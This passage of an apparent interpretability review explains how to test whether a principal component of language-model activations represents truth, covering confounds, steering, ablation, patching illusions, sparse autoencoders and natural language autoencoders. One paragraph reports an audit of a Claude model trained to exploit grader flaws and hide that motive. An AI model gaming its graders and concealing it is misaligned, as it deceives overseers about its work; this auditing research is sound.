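Li and colleagues found a dominant component while studying their six properties of a prompt. For each property, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts with the same question and opposite framings. In one pair, the answer will be scored in one prompt and a friend is asking casually in the other. They computed the difference of means for each property and ran PCA on the six differences. The first component explained between 68 and 97 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. They interpret it as a shared signal that the prompt has been modified.

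That interpretation is doubtful because both prompts in a pair contain an added framing. A signal that a framing is present should largely cancel when one prompt's activations are subtracted from the other's, unless the signal is stronger for one framing. The first component would also dominate if one of the six difference vectors were much larger than the rest, or if a few dimensions had very large activations, as Reblitz-Richardson found in other Qwen and Llama models. In Llama 4, a second component explained almost all of the remaining variance, which fits poorly with a single shared signal.

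A direct test would add prompts with no framing and prompts with irrelevant framing, such as a remark about the weather. If the component tracks whether a prompt was modified, all the framed prompts should have similar scores, and the unframed prompts should score differently. The same concern would apply to the invented example if the team had added a phrase such as "It is well known that" to more of the true statements than the false ones.

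### Correctness and the model's own judgement

A model's judgement of its own answers usually matches their correctness, so a direction fitted to correctness may track that judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question about mathematics or film casts, Lu sampled eight answers and kept one correct and one wrong answer if both occurred. The model then judged each answer in a separate prompt, and Lu discarded pairs in which either judgement was uncertain. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

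This gives four groups with mean activations μ_A (correct and endorsed), μ_B (correct but rejected), μ_C (wrong but endorsed) and μ_D (wrong and rejected). Lu computed one direction for judgement and one for correctness:

θ_judgement = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

θ_correctness = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

They add up to μ_A − μ_D, the difference a researcher would get by comparing only the answers on which correctness and judgement agree.

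The informative answers are in groups B and C, where the model's judgement and actual correctness disagree. Lu fitted both directions on one subject and tested them on the other. The judgement direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.57 and 0.93 (0.5 is chance). The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44 at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so it tended to put the wrong answers first. Even an ordinary difference of means between all correct and all wrong answers favoured wrong answers that the model endorsed. The gap between the two directions remained in all eight comparisons after adjusting for the length and probability of the answers.

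A direction unrelated to correctness should score about 0.5, so scores below that need an explanation. A yes/no judgement may be too coarse to capture how firmly the model endorses an answer. If the model endorses correct answers more firmly than wrong ones, θ_correctness still contains some judgement, which lowers its score on examples where judgement and correctness disagree.

The result is also weaker evidence about truth directions than it may appear. A model can't encode whether an answer is correct when it gets the answer wrong and has no way to check it. If the model has an internal estimate of truth and reports that estimate when asked, its answer and the truth disagree exactly when the estimate is wrong. A direction that tracks this estimate would behave much as Lu observed. Lu notes that the signal could equally reflect commitment to an answer.

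In the invented example, the team could ask the model whether each of the 200 statements is true. If it judged 95 per cent of them correctly, its judgement would differ from the truth on only 10, so the team would need harder statements. If the component followed the model's judgement rather than the truth where the two differed, "true" would be the wrong name for it.

### Falsehood and impossibility

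A component might separate true statements from impossible ones, such as the claim that a shape is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, by tracking whether a statement makes sense. It might then fail on ordinary falsehoods such as "Lyon is in Peru", which describes something possible.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied the impossible end of this range in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The 85 prompts consisted of 17 contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles, each with three rewordings and a coherent counterpart, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle." A linear probe distinguished the coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on cases it had not seen in any wording. Classifiers using only token count or wording reached at most 0.54.

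Every coherent statement was written as a counterpart for comparison, so the probe could have learned whatever distinguishes such counterparts. The experiment also had no separate group of ordinary falsehoods, so it can't show whether falsehood and impossibility have different directions.

Lee also found that the first component at layer 12, which explained 92.2 per cent of the variance, had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector. After Lee rescaled every activation to length 1, the first component explained only 26.1 per cent. A component like this would track any label whose two classes differ in activation length, so the team in the invented example should check for such a difference before looking for a concept.

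Separating falsehood from impossibility takes at least three groups of statements: true, false but possible, and impossible. A truth component should score the last two groups alike, and a coherence component should score the first two alike. The false but possible statements need care because they are often implausible too. A study described in Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) compared activations for sentences about commonplace, improbable and impossible events in several models. The team could make a similar comparison and add surprising truths, such as "Reno is further west than Los Angeles." If the component gave these truths low scores, it would be tracking plausibility.

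### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

Researchers can pair each true statement with a false one of the same length, topic and template. To check the matching, they can train a classifier on the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, using single words and short sequences of words, and found accuracy close to chance on most of them. If the component's correlation with truth disappears in the matched statements, then length, topic or template produced it. If the correlation survives, the fame of the places mentioned could still explain it, because a classifier trained only on wording can't detect whether a city absent from its training data is famous.

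To rule out fame as the explanation, the team needs to cross it with truth, using 50 new statements of each kind: true and famous, true and obscure, false and famous, false and obscure. The team then scores these statements on the original component, without running PCA again, because a new PCA could return a different direction. Fame no longer predicts truth in this set, so a component that follows fame should have a correlation with truth of about zero. With 200 statements, the measured correlation would usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14 by chance, and a result in that range would count heavily against a new concept. The team can only run this test if it has already thought of fame as a possible explanation.

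In a minimal pair, changing one word can turn a true statement into a false one, as in "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". This holds constant everything about the city, including properties the team never considered. The countries still differ, so each should appear equally often in true and false statements. Formal rules allow tighter control. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of mathematics and code prompts that can differ only in whether they break a rule, for example by dividing by zero.

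If the hypothetical component followed fame, the true statement would score higher in about 50 of 100 pairs, and the count would rarely fall outside 40 to 60 by chance. If the component passes this test, at least one other explanation remains. It could be following how probable the text is, because the false statement is usually also the less probable one.

To test **transfer**, the team keeps the component and its sign fixed and scores statements on another subject, such as chemistry, that don't mention cities. *How High Is 0.6?* shows why this test needs a baseline too. Marks and Tegmark's probes for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, trained on comparisons of numbers, reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons reached 0.49 on those translations, so the wording can't explain the probes' success.

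If the invented component's correlation vanished on chemistry, or changed sign from one subject to the next, the component would not be a general concept of truth. It could still be a narrower one, since Ying and colleagues found truth directions that work on only one type of statement. A correlation that held across subjects would not settle the question either, because Lu's judgement direction also transferred.

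The most demanding test reverses the confound so that it predicts the opposite label. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier trained on the wording of statements such as "sixty is larger than fifty" got every statement wrong when tested on ones with "smaller". It had probably learned that statements with a high first number are true, but in the new set those statements are false. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07 on the same test, so it had mostly learned the same pattern. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

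For the invented example, let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let f be +1 for famous cities and −1 for obscure ones, and suppose that the component's score is

s = at + bf + noise

If ρ is the correlation between truth and fame, half the gap between the average true and false scores is a + ρb. In the original statements, ρ is 0.6 and half the gap is also 0.6 standard deviations of the score. The team then collects statements in which 20 of the 100 true ones and 80 of the 100 false ones mention a famous city, so ρ is −0.6. Half the gap would stay at 0.6 if the component followed only truth and fall to −0.6 if it followed only fame. A result of 0.2 would mean that a is 0.4 and b is about 0.33, so the component tracks both. Reversing the correlation is a stronger test than crossing because the two explanations predict opposite signs, which are easier to tell apart when the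 measurement is weak or noisy.

### Patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people

Most of these tests rely on the assumption that people can recognise a confound. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenged that assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Adversarial examples are inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to make a mistake, such as an altered photograph of a dog that a network classifies as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes often contain patterns that people can't see but that predict "cat" in new photographs.

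They call a feature f useful if E[y f(x)] is positive, where y is +1 or −1 for the label. A useful feature is non-robust if this association fails once someone may make small changes to the input, so that

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≤ 0

where δ ranges over the permitted changes.

To test the idea, researchers took small photographs from ten classes, altered each one slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, these looked like ordinary pictures with random labels. A new network trained only on them still classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

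In a second version, every picture received the label of the next class in the list, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. This repeats the reversal test, with everything people can see as the confound. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of normal photographs correctly, which it could have done only by relying on the invisible changes.

Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* the same year. Gabriel Goh found that the alterations in the random version also contained faint traces of visible features, which explains part of the 63.3 per cent but not the second version's result. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new one nothing useful about normal photographs, so some adversarial examples reflect only flaws in one model. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's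 mistakes on unaltered pictures. The relabelled images may therefore work partly because they pass on what the first network had learned.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. A small change to the input can exploit this interference by nudging many features at once. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easily the network could be fooled, and training against adversarial examples reduced superposition. Such training also reduced superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. If Gorton and Lewis are right, a pattern that looks meaningless may be a sum of small effects on features that people could understand one at a time. They would still need to explain why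 the pattern helps a network trained from scratch. Perhaps networks trained on similar data arrange their overlapping directions in similar ways.

In the invented example, the team can't dismiss the component as an artefact just because nobody can describe what it tracks. A direction can predict labels on new data, even when every visible clue points to the opposite label, without matching anything people would recognise. The team also can't call the component "truth" just because it predicts truth. It might instead track the equivalent of an invisible pixel pattern, such as a habit in how people phrase true sentences that is too faint and scattered for a reader or a simple word-based classifier to notice. Held-out statements from the same source would share that habit, but statements that someone else wrote, or that a program assembled from a table of facts, might not.

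## Does the model use the component?

A component can track truth without tracking any confound and still not affect what the model does. To test whether the model uses it, the team in the invented example has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Reading, adding, removing and swapping

A probe reads a label and leaves the activations as they are. Steering adds a direction v, of length 1, to the activation with strength α:

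h′ = h + αv

Ablation removes what distinguishes an input along v, by replacing its score with the average score:

h′ = h − [v · (h − h̄)]v

(Some researchers set the score to zero instead, which can be an abnormal value if the average is far from zero.) Patching gives input B the score of another input, A:

h_B′ = h_B + [v · (h_A − h_B)]v

Suppose that the team asks the model whether each statement is true, and measures z, the log-odds of the answer "true" over "false". Let g be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z for a small step in each direction of activation space. For small changes, the effects on z are approximately:

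- steering: α(g · v)
- ablation: −[v · (h − h̄)](g · v)
- patching: [v · (h_A − h_B)](g · v)

A probe can distinguish true from false statements if their scores v · h differ, whatever g · v is. Steering works if g · v isn't zero, even if the scores never vary in ordinary text, so it shows that the direction can influence the answer but not that it normally does. Ablation and patching work only if the scores differ and g · v isn't zero, so they are better tests of whether the model uses the direction.

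An ablation that doesn't change the model's output is weaker evidence than one that does, because the model may hold the same information in another direction or at another token. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work in which normally inactive parts of a language model took over after researchers removed another part.

### Why steering cannot single out a direction

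To first order, the effect of steering on z depends on v only through g · v, so adding any vector v₀ with g · v₀ = 0 leaves z unchanged. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions meet this condition for any one input.

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) extend the argument to the whole output. If v is a steering vector and J is the matrix of gradients for all the logits (the scores of the possible next tokens), then J(v + v₀) = Jv whenever Jv₀ = 0. Infinitely many steering vectors therefore have the same effect, and no test of the output can show which one represents the concept.

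It is uncertain how many directions the later layers ignore completely, because a model has far more logits than dimensions. Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and found none that all the later attention heads ignored when choosing which tokens to read. But a direction with a negligible effect causes the same difficulty in practice.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality, and used classifiers to score the resulting texts. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. However, a random direction would usually have little effect on a given trait even if the later layers used every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering with differences of means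 and steering with first principal components. In Llama, the two vectors for sentiment had a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Both vectors could have had equally strong effects, or both could have had weak ones. Comparing the steered texts with unsteered text would distinguish these possibilities.

In the invented example, the component has a cosine of up to 0.10 with each named direction. If its cosine with certainty is 0.10, adding 20 units along the component also adds 2 units along the certainty direction. If the model is very sensitive to certainty, those 2 units might be enough to change its output. The team should therefore also steer with u − Pu, the part of the component outside the named subspace.

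### Controls for removing a high-variance component

Ablating a component changes the activations by an average squared distance equal to the component's variance. If the invented component accounts for 4 per cent of the total variance, ablating it removes about 160 times as much variance as ablating a uniformly random direction. Ablating it might then do more damage simply because the change is larger, and might also impair many unrelated abilities.

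The controls therefore have to match the variance removed. The team can ablate neighbouring components with similar variance, or a random subspace of about 164 dimensions, which would also hold about 4 per cent of the variance. It can also shift each activation in a random direction by the same distance as the original ablation. No single control is ideal, because the random subspace spreads the change over many directions and the model may use the neighbouring components for something else.

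Even when ablations move an activation the same distance, the size of the change in the logits is a poor guide to the effect on the model's predictions. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) ablated parts of the final activation, where no later layer can compensate. One ablation removed the 5 per cent of directions that move the logits least. The controls ablated random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, rescaled to move the activation the same distance. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, removing the 5 per cent moved the logits less than the controls did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

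This happens because most logits belong to words the model would never produce. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the small difference between the logits for "cup" and "glass", and the 5 per cent of directions hold a large share of such differences. The change in the probabilities exceeded the controls' on average, but in only 47 to 68 per cent of texts, depending on the model. When the logits moved by the same amount, the excess over the controls was much smaller for a subspace of the directions with the most variance. The team should therefore measure the effect on the model's answer rather than how far the activations or logits move.

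### The patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can mislead, even though it seems safer than steering because it uses scores that real inputs produce. The patching effect is the product of v · (h_A − h_B) and g · v, and each factor can come from a different part of the direction v. The first comes from a part they call disconnected, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second from a part they call dormant, which could affect the output but hardly varies. Patching along the sum of the two parts uses the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to an unusual value.

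Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the network normally copies x through the third value alone. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the intended output, even though the patch doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the signal.

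Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should answer "Mary", and it does so partly by tracking which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100 per cent means the model has no preference, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong name.

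| What they patched | Fall in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An MLP layer processes each token separately and adds its output to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds. The MLP layer's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect the output. The direction in this layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. For the residual stream,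 "disconnected" meant only that three attention heads known to matter for the task did not use that part. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

### The reply and later work

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network represents information, and that useful directions will often have a disconnected part because nothing prevents activations from naturally varying along it. To show this, they apply the test to (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct in the copying network. Removing its disconnected part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so the test would reject it.

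The 20 per cent figure holds only if the remaining direction is not rescaled, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before patching. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss larger. The remaining direction becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it from 5 into 1 gives 5. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, because only one direction affects this network's output. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

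Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part can matter even if it can't reverse the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results support that point. No single attention head in layer 8 changed any answers, but a direction in the layer's combined attention output did so about 48 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues also object that in a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for other facts.

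Later work acknowledges the problem but has not found a general way to detect it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from normal activations from "pernicious" ones, which can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that distance from normal activations can't separate the two, because both kinds depart from them. No one knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, either.

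Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a partial resolution in *Whose Effect Is It?* by comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the direction lowered the preference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8 per cent, so the rest of the layer must have raised it by about 55 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility but thought it unlikely that so many layers would contain real signals that cancel out.

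Tanyel and Ayvaz also found why trained directions so often have a larger effect than replacing the entire activation. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, a DAS direction in the final activation moved the log-odds three times as far as replacing that whole activation did. This happens because the usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses the direction.

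PCA doesn't train a component to have a large effect, so the invented component's effect isn't inflated in this way unless the team tests many components and reports the most effective one. Comparing its effect with that of the whole activation is still worthwhile, but passing this test doesn't prove that the model uses the component, because the misleading direction in the copying network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

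### Probes that read a label but barely affect the output

A probe can fail an intervention test even when the model does use the concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one reason using principal components. The components' scores are uncorrelated, so a least-squares probe sets the weight on each component separately:

wᵢ = cov(sᵢ, y) / (λᵢ + κ/n)

Here sᵢ is the score on component i, λᵢ is its variance, y is the target and n is the number of examples. The penalty κ discourages large weights, and κ = 0 gives ordinary least squares.

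Without a penalty, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance λᵢ, so a very small variance can produce a large weight. In a sample of n examples, a component unrelated to the target typically has a covariance of √λᵢ · σ_y/√n by chance, where σ_y is the target's standard deviation. Its weight is then about σ_y/√(nλᵢ), which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. With a penalty, the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

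Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the component, with 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They replaced the score in one person's activation with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 for the ordinary probe, the same as without any replacement. It was 7.1 for a probe with the best penalty and 6.4 for a direction trained by DAS. The ordinary probe was 85 degrees from the DAS direction, and the penalised probe was 26 degrees from it.

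Testing on held-out data gave some warning in Llama, where the ordinary probe predicted new people's birth years much less accurately. It gave no warning in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. In that model, the ordinary probe predicted held-out data better than the penalised one, but steering along it had almost no effect. Over 90 per cent of the ordinary probe's squared weight lay on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is so small that rounding error may partly explain the result.

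The test also disadvantages low-variance directions. The ordinary Llama probe's direction had a variance of 0.02, against 3.8 for the penalised probe's, so swapping scores between people moved the activation about 13 times less. The result shows that the model makes little use of the natural variation along that direction, but a larger push might still have an effect. High variance alone doesn't mean that the model uses a direction either. The first component had a variance of 25,570, and the best penalised probe gave it little weight.

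This affects how the team should compare its component with a truth probe. Suppose that truth has a standard deviation of 1, and that the team's component has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 6 with truth, so their correlation is 0.6. A second, unimportant component has a variance of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.006 with truth, so their correlation is 0.06. Ordinary least squares gives the first component a weight of 0.06 and the second a weight of 0.6. If these are the only two weights, the cosine between the probe and the team's component is about 0.10, even though that component predicts truth much better. With κ/n = 1, the cosine rises to above 0.99.

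A small cosine similarity between a component and an unpenalised probe is therefore poor evidence that the component represents something else. If steering along a probe fails, that is also not enough to conclude that the model ignores the concept. Li and colleagues drew that conclusion about the intended audience of a prompt. The theory covers least-squares probes, and it remains to be tested whether logistic probes behave the same way.

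### Representing a concept and acting on it

The direction that represents a concept most consistently may not be the one that causes the model to perform a task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared two kinds of vector, each the sum of a few attention heads' outputs. For function vectors, they chose the heads whose outputs most improved the model's answers when patched into a prompt with corrupted examples. For concept vectors, they chose heads whose outputs were similar across prompts that shared a concept, such as "antonym", even when the language or question format differed.

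The two methods mostly chose different heads, although in similar layers. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues also report that function vectors steered the model better on the kind of prompt they came from, while concept vectors steered it more consistently on other kinds. So concept vectors can influence the output even though the model relies mainly on other heads for the task. The invented component could likewise track truth across many formats but contribute little to the model's answers in any one of them.

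Interventions can also change more than the intended concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the learned features predicted only one of the four concepts, but steering the best feature for one concept often shifted others.

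Selectivity is the effect of steering a feature on the intended value, such as "past tense", divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. With eight other values, a score of 0.5 means that they moved a quarter as much as the intended one on average. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects. But the steering used five times each feature's maximum activation, and the effects were measured with probes on the final layer, so gentler steering might disturb the generated text less.

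### Measuring use in the invented example

The team needs new pairs of statements that differ by one word, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru", each followed by a question asking whether it is true. A good first test is to replace the whole activation for the false statement with the one for the true statement, at the layer and token where the team found the component. If this hardly changes the answer, the model may be using information about truth from another token, and testing the component at this one would reveal little.

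Suppose the whole patch raises the log-odds of "true" by 2.0 on average, and patching only the component's score raises them by 0.6. For comparison, the team draws 99 covariance-matched random directions and moves each activation along each one as far as the component's patch moved it. If the largest average change, up or down, is 0.15, the component's effect is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The team should also patch only the part of the component outside the named subspace. If the effect falls from 0.6 to 0.1, most of it came from certainty, sentiment or formality.

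Next, the team replaces the component's score with its average for every statement. If the model's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent, but only to 93 per cent when the team does the same to neighbouring components with similar variance, the damage is specific to this component. The team also checks the model's predictions on ordinary text, which should get no worse than they do with the neighbouring components. If accuracy stays at 95 per cent, the model may still use the component, because it may have a second copy of the information.

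The team doesn't need extreme values to steer the model, because a shift of 1.2 standard deviations moves the average false statement to the average score of a true one. The log-odds should rise with a positive shift and fall with a negative one. The team should also ask the model to explain its answers, and have people who don't know which explanations came from steered runs rate them for certainty, sentiment and formality. If the explanations become more confident while the verdicts stay the same, the model uses the component for tone, even though the component's scores track truth.

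## How can an unnamed direction be given a meaning, and has it been done?

Suppose the component in the invented example keeps tracking truth on new subjects, adds information that certainty, sentiment and formality lack, and affects the model's answers, but still has no name. A useful name is a description that lets someone who has never seen the scores predict the scores of new statements, so the team can test a proposed name by checking those predictions.

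### Reading the statements at both ends

The team can start by reading the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 200 statements. If the correlation is 0.6 and scores are normally distributed within each class, about 19 of the 20 highest-scoring statements would be true and about 19 of the 20 lowest-scoring would be false. Most readers would conclude that the component means "true", even if it tracks something else.

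However, the label accounts for only 36 per cent of the variance in the scores. The other 64 per cent is variation among the true statements and among the false ones. The team should therefore compare the highest-scoring statements with the lowest-scoring ones within each group. If the high-scoring statements mention famous cities in both groups, fame is a good candidate. If they sound certain in the true group but hesitant in the false group, the component may track a combination of properties, like the exclusive-or discussed earlier.

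The team may also find no pattern within either label. That would be consistent with a component that tracks truth itself, with the remaining variance coming from many small, unrelated properties. This comparison can therefore support the name "truth" only if readers had a fair chance of noticing an alternative.

### Predicting the scores blind

One person reads some of the statements and their scores, then writes a description. A second person, who has seen only the description, rates how well it fits each of 100 new statements. The team then correlates these ratings with the component's scores for the same statements.

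This correlation has to be computed within each label. A rater who ignored the description and guessed which statements were true could reach 0.6 across the whole set. Subtracting each label's average from both the ratings and the scores removes that advantage. The new statements should also cover the whole range of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve and the ratings correlate with them at 0.35, using only statements from the top and bottom tenths would raise the correlation to about 0.56.

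With 100 statements, a useless description would usually have a within-label correlation between −0.2 and 0.2. But a correlation of 0.35 may still be unremarkable, because many directions in the activations vary with length, topic or style, and a careful reader can describe those too. The team needs descriptions of covariance-matched random directions for comparison. The same person should write these and the component's description without knowing which direction is the component. If the component's description predicts its scores better than each of 19 random directions' descriptions predicts its own, the p-value is 1 in 20.

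The team can also test whether a component's description predicts the scores of other directions. If "well-known facts about places" predicts the component's scores at 0.35 and those of several random directions almost as well, it describes the dataset more than the component.

### Building a description from a dictionary

Many directions in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already have descriptions. The team can try to write its component u as a sum of a few SAE directions d_j, by choosing weights a_j that minimise

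|u − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

where a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The weights should be allowed to be negative, because the low end of the component needs describing as much as the high end. For this reason the SAE's own encoder is a poor tool for the job: it expects an activation and usually returns only weights of zero or more.

A partial match is easy to get by chance. If the dictionary consisted of 16,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 50 that best matched a new random direction would account for about 12 per cent of its squared length. The team should run the same search on random directions and compare both the fit and the number of SAE directions needed. This method cannot describe anything the SAE leaves in its reconstruction error.

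*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) works from the data instead of the geometry. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects the features that best predict a target, such as how many people click on a headline, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis to test on other texts. The team could use the component's within-label scores as the target. With the truth label as the target, the method would select features that predict the label, and these might have nothing to do with the component.

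### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes one activation h and writes a short text z. The reconstructor takes only z and produces an estimate ĥ of h. Training reduces the average of |h − ĥ|², which rewards the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

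This objective does not require the text to be readable or true. So that the two parts would start with readable text, the researchers first trained them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be processing at a given point in a passage. After this training, the two parts together explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent in three Claude models.

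The two parts could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the usable information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. They also edited explanations and used the resulting change in the reconstruction to steer the model. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a matching line about half the time.

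Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that grade its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. However, the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the motive. Its explanations might partly reflect that knowledge, as well as the activations they were supposed to describe.

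The team wants to describe a direction, but an NLA describes an activation. The team could run the NLA on high- and low-scoring statements with the same label and look for claims that appear mostly in one group. It could also write two explanations that differ only in the proposed concept, reconstruct an activation from each, and measure the cosine between the difference of the two activations and the component.

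Before doing either, the team should check that the component survives the round trip. An NLA that explains 70 per cent of the variance leaves out 30 per cent, and the invented component holds only 4 per cent, so it could be missing entirely. The share of its variance that the NLA recovers is

1 − E[(u · h − u · ĥ)²] / Var(u · h)

If this is near zero, the explanations contain little usable information about the component, however sensible they sound.

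### False claims that reconstruct well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the explanations contain many false claims about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for their Opus 4.6 NLA, 64 per cent of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named entities and 24 per cent of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for repeated themes, because claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

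The same work tested whether NLAs need accurate explanations by training two on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After the full training, the first NLA explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, although 99.3 per cent of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Even in the first NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

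One reason may be that the false explanations still quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that last word, explained 67 per cent of the variance. The experiment used a small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup, so a larger NLA may be more accurate than the normal one tested here. The comparison still shows that good reconstruction is not evidence that a description is true. A team that uses an NLA to propose a name therefore needs the blind test as much as a team that relies on its own reading.

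### Concepts that a describing model learns to omit

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They let the team ask directly whether a statement mentions a famous city, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10 per cent.

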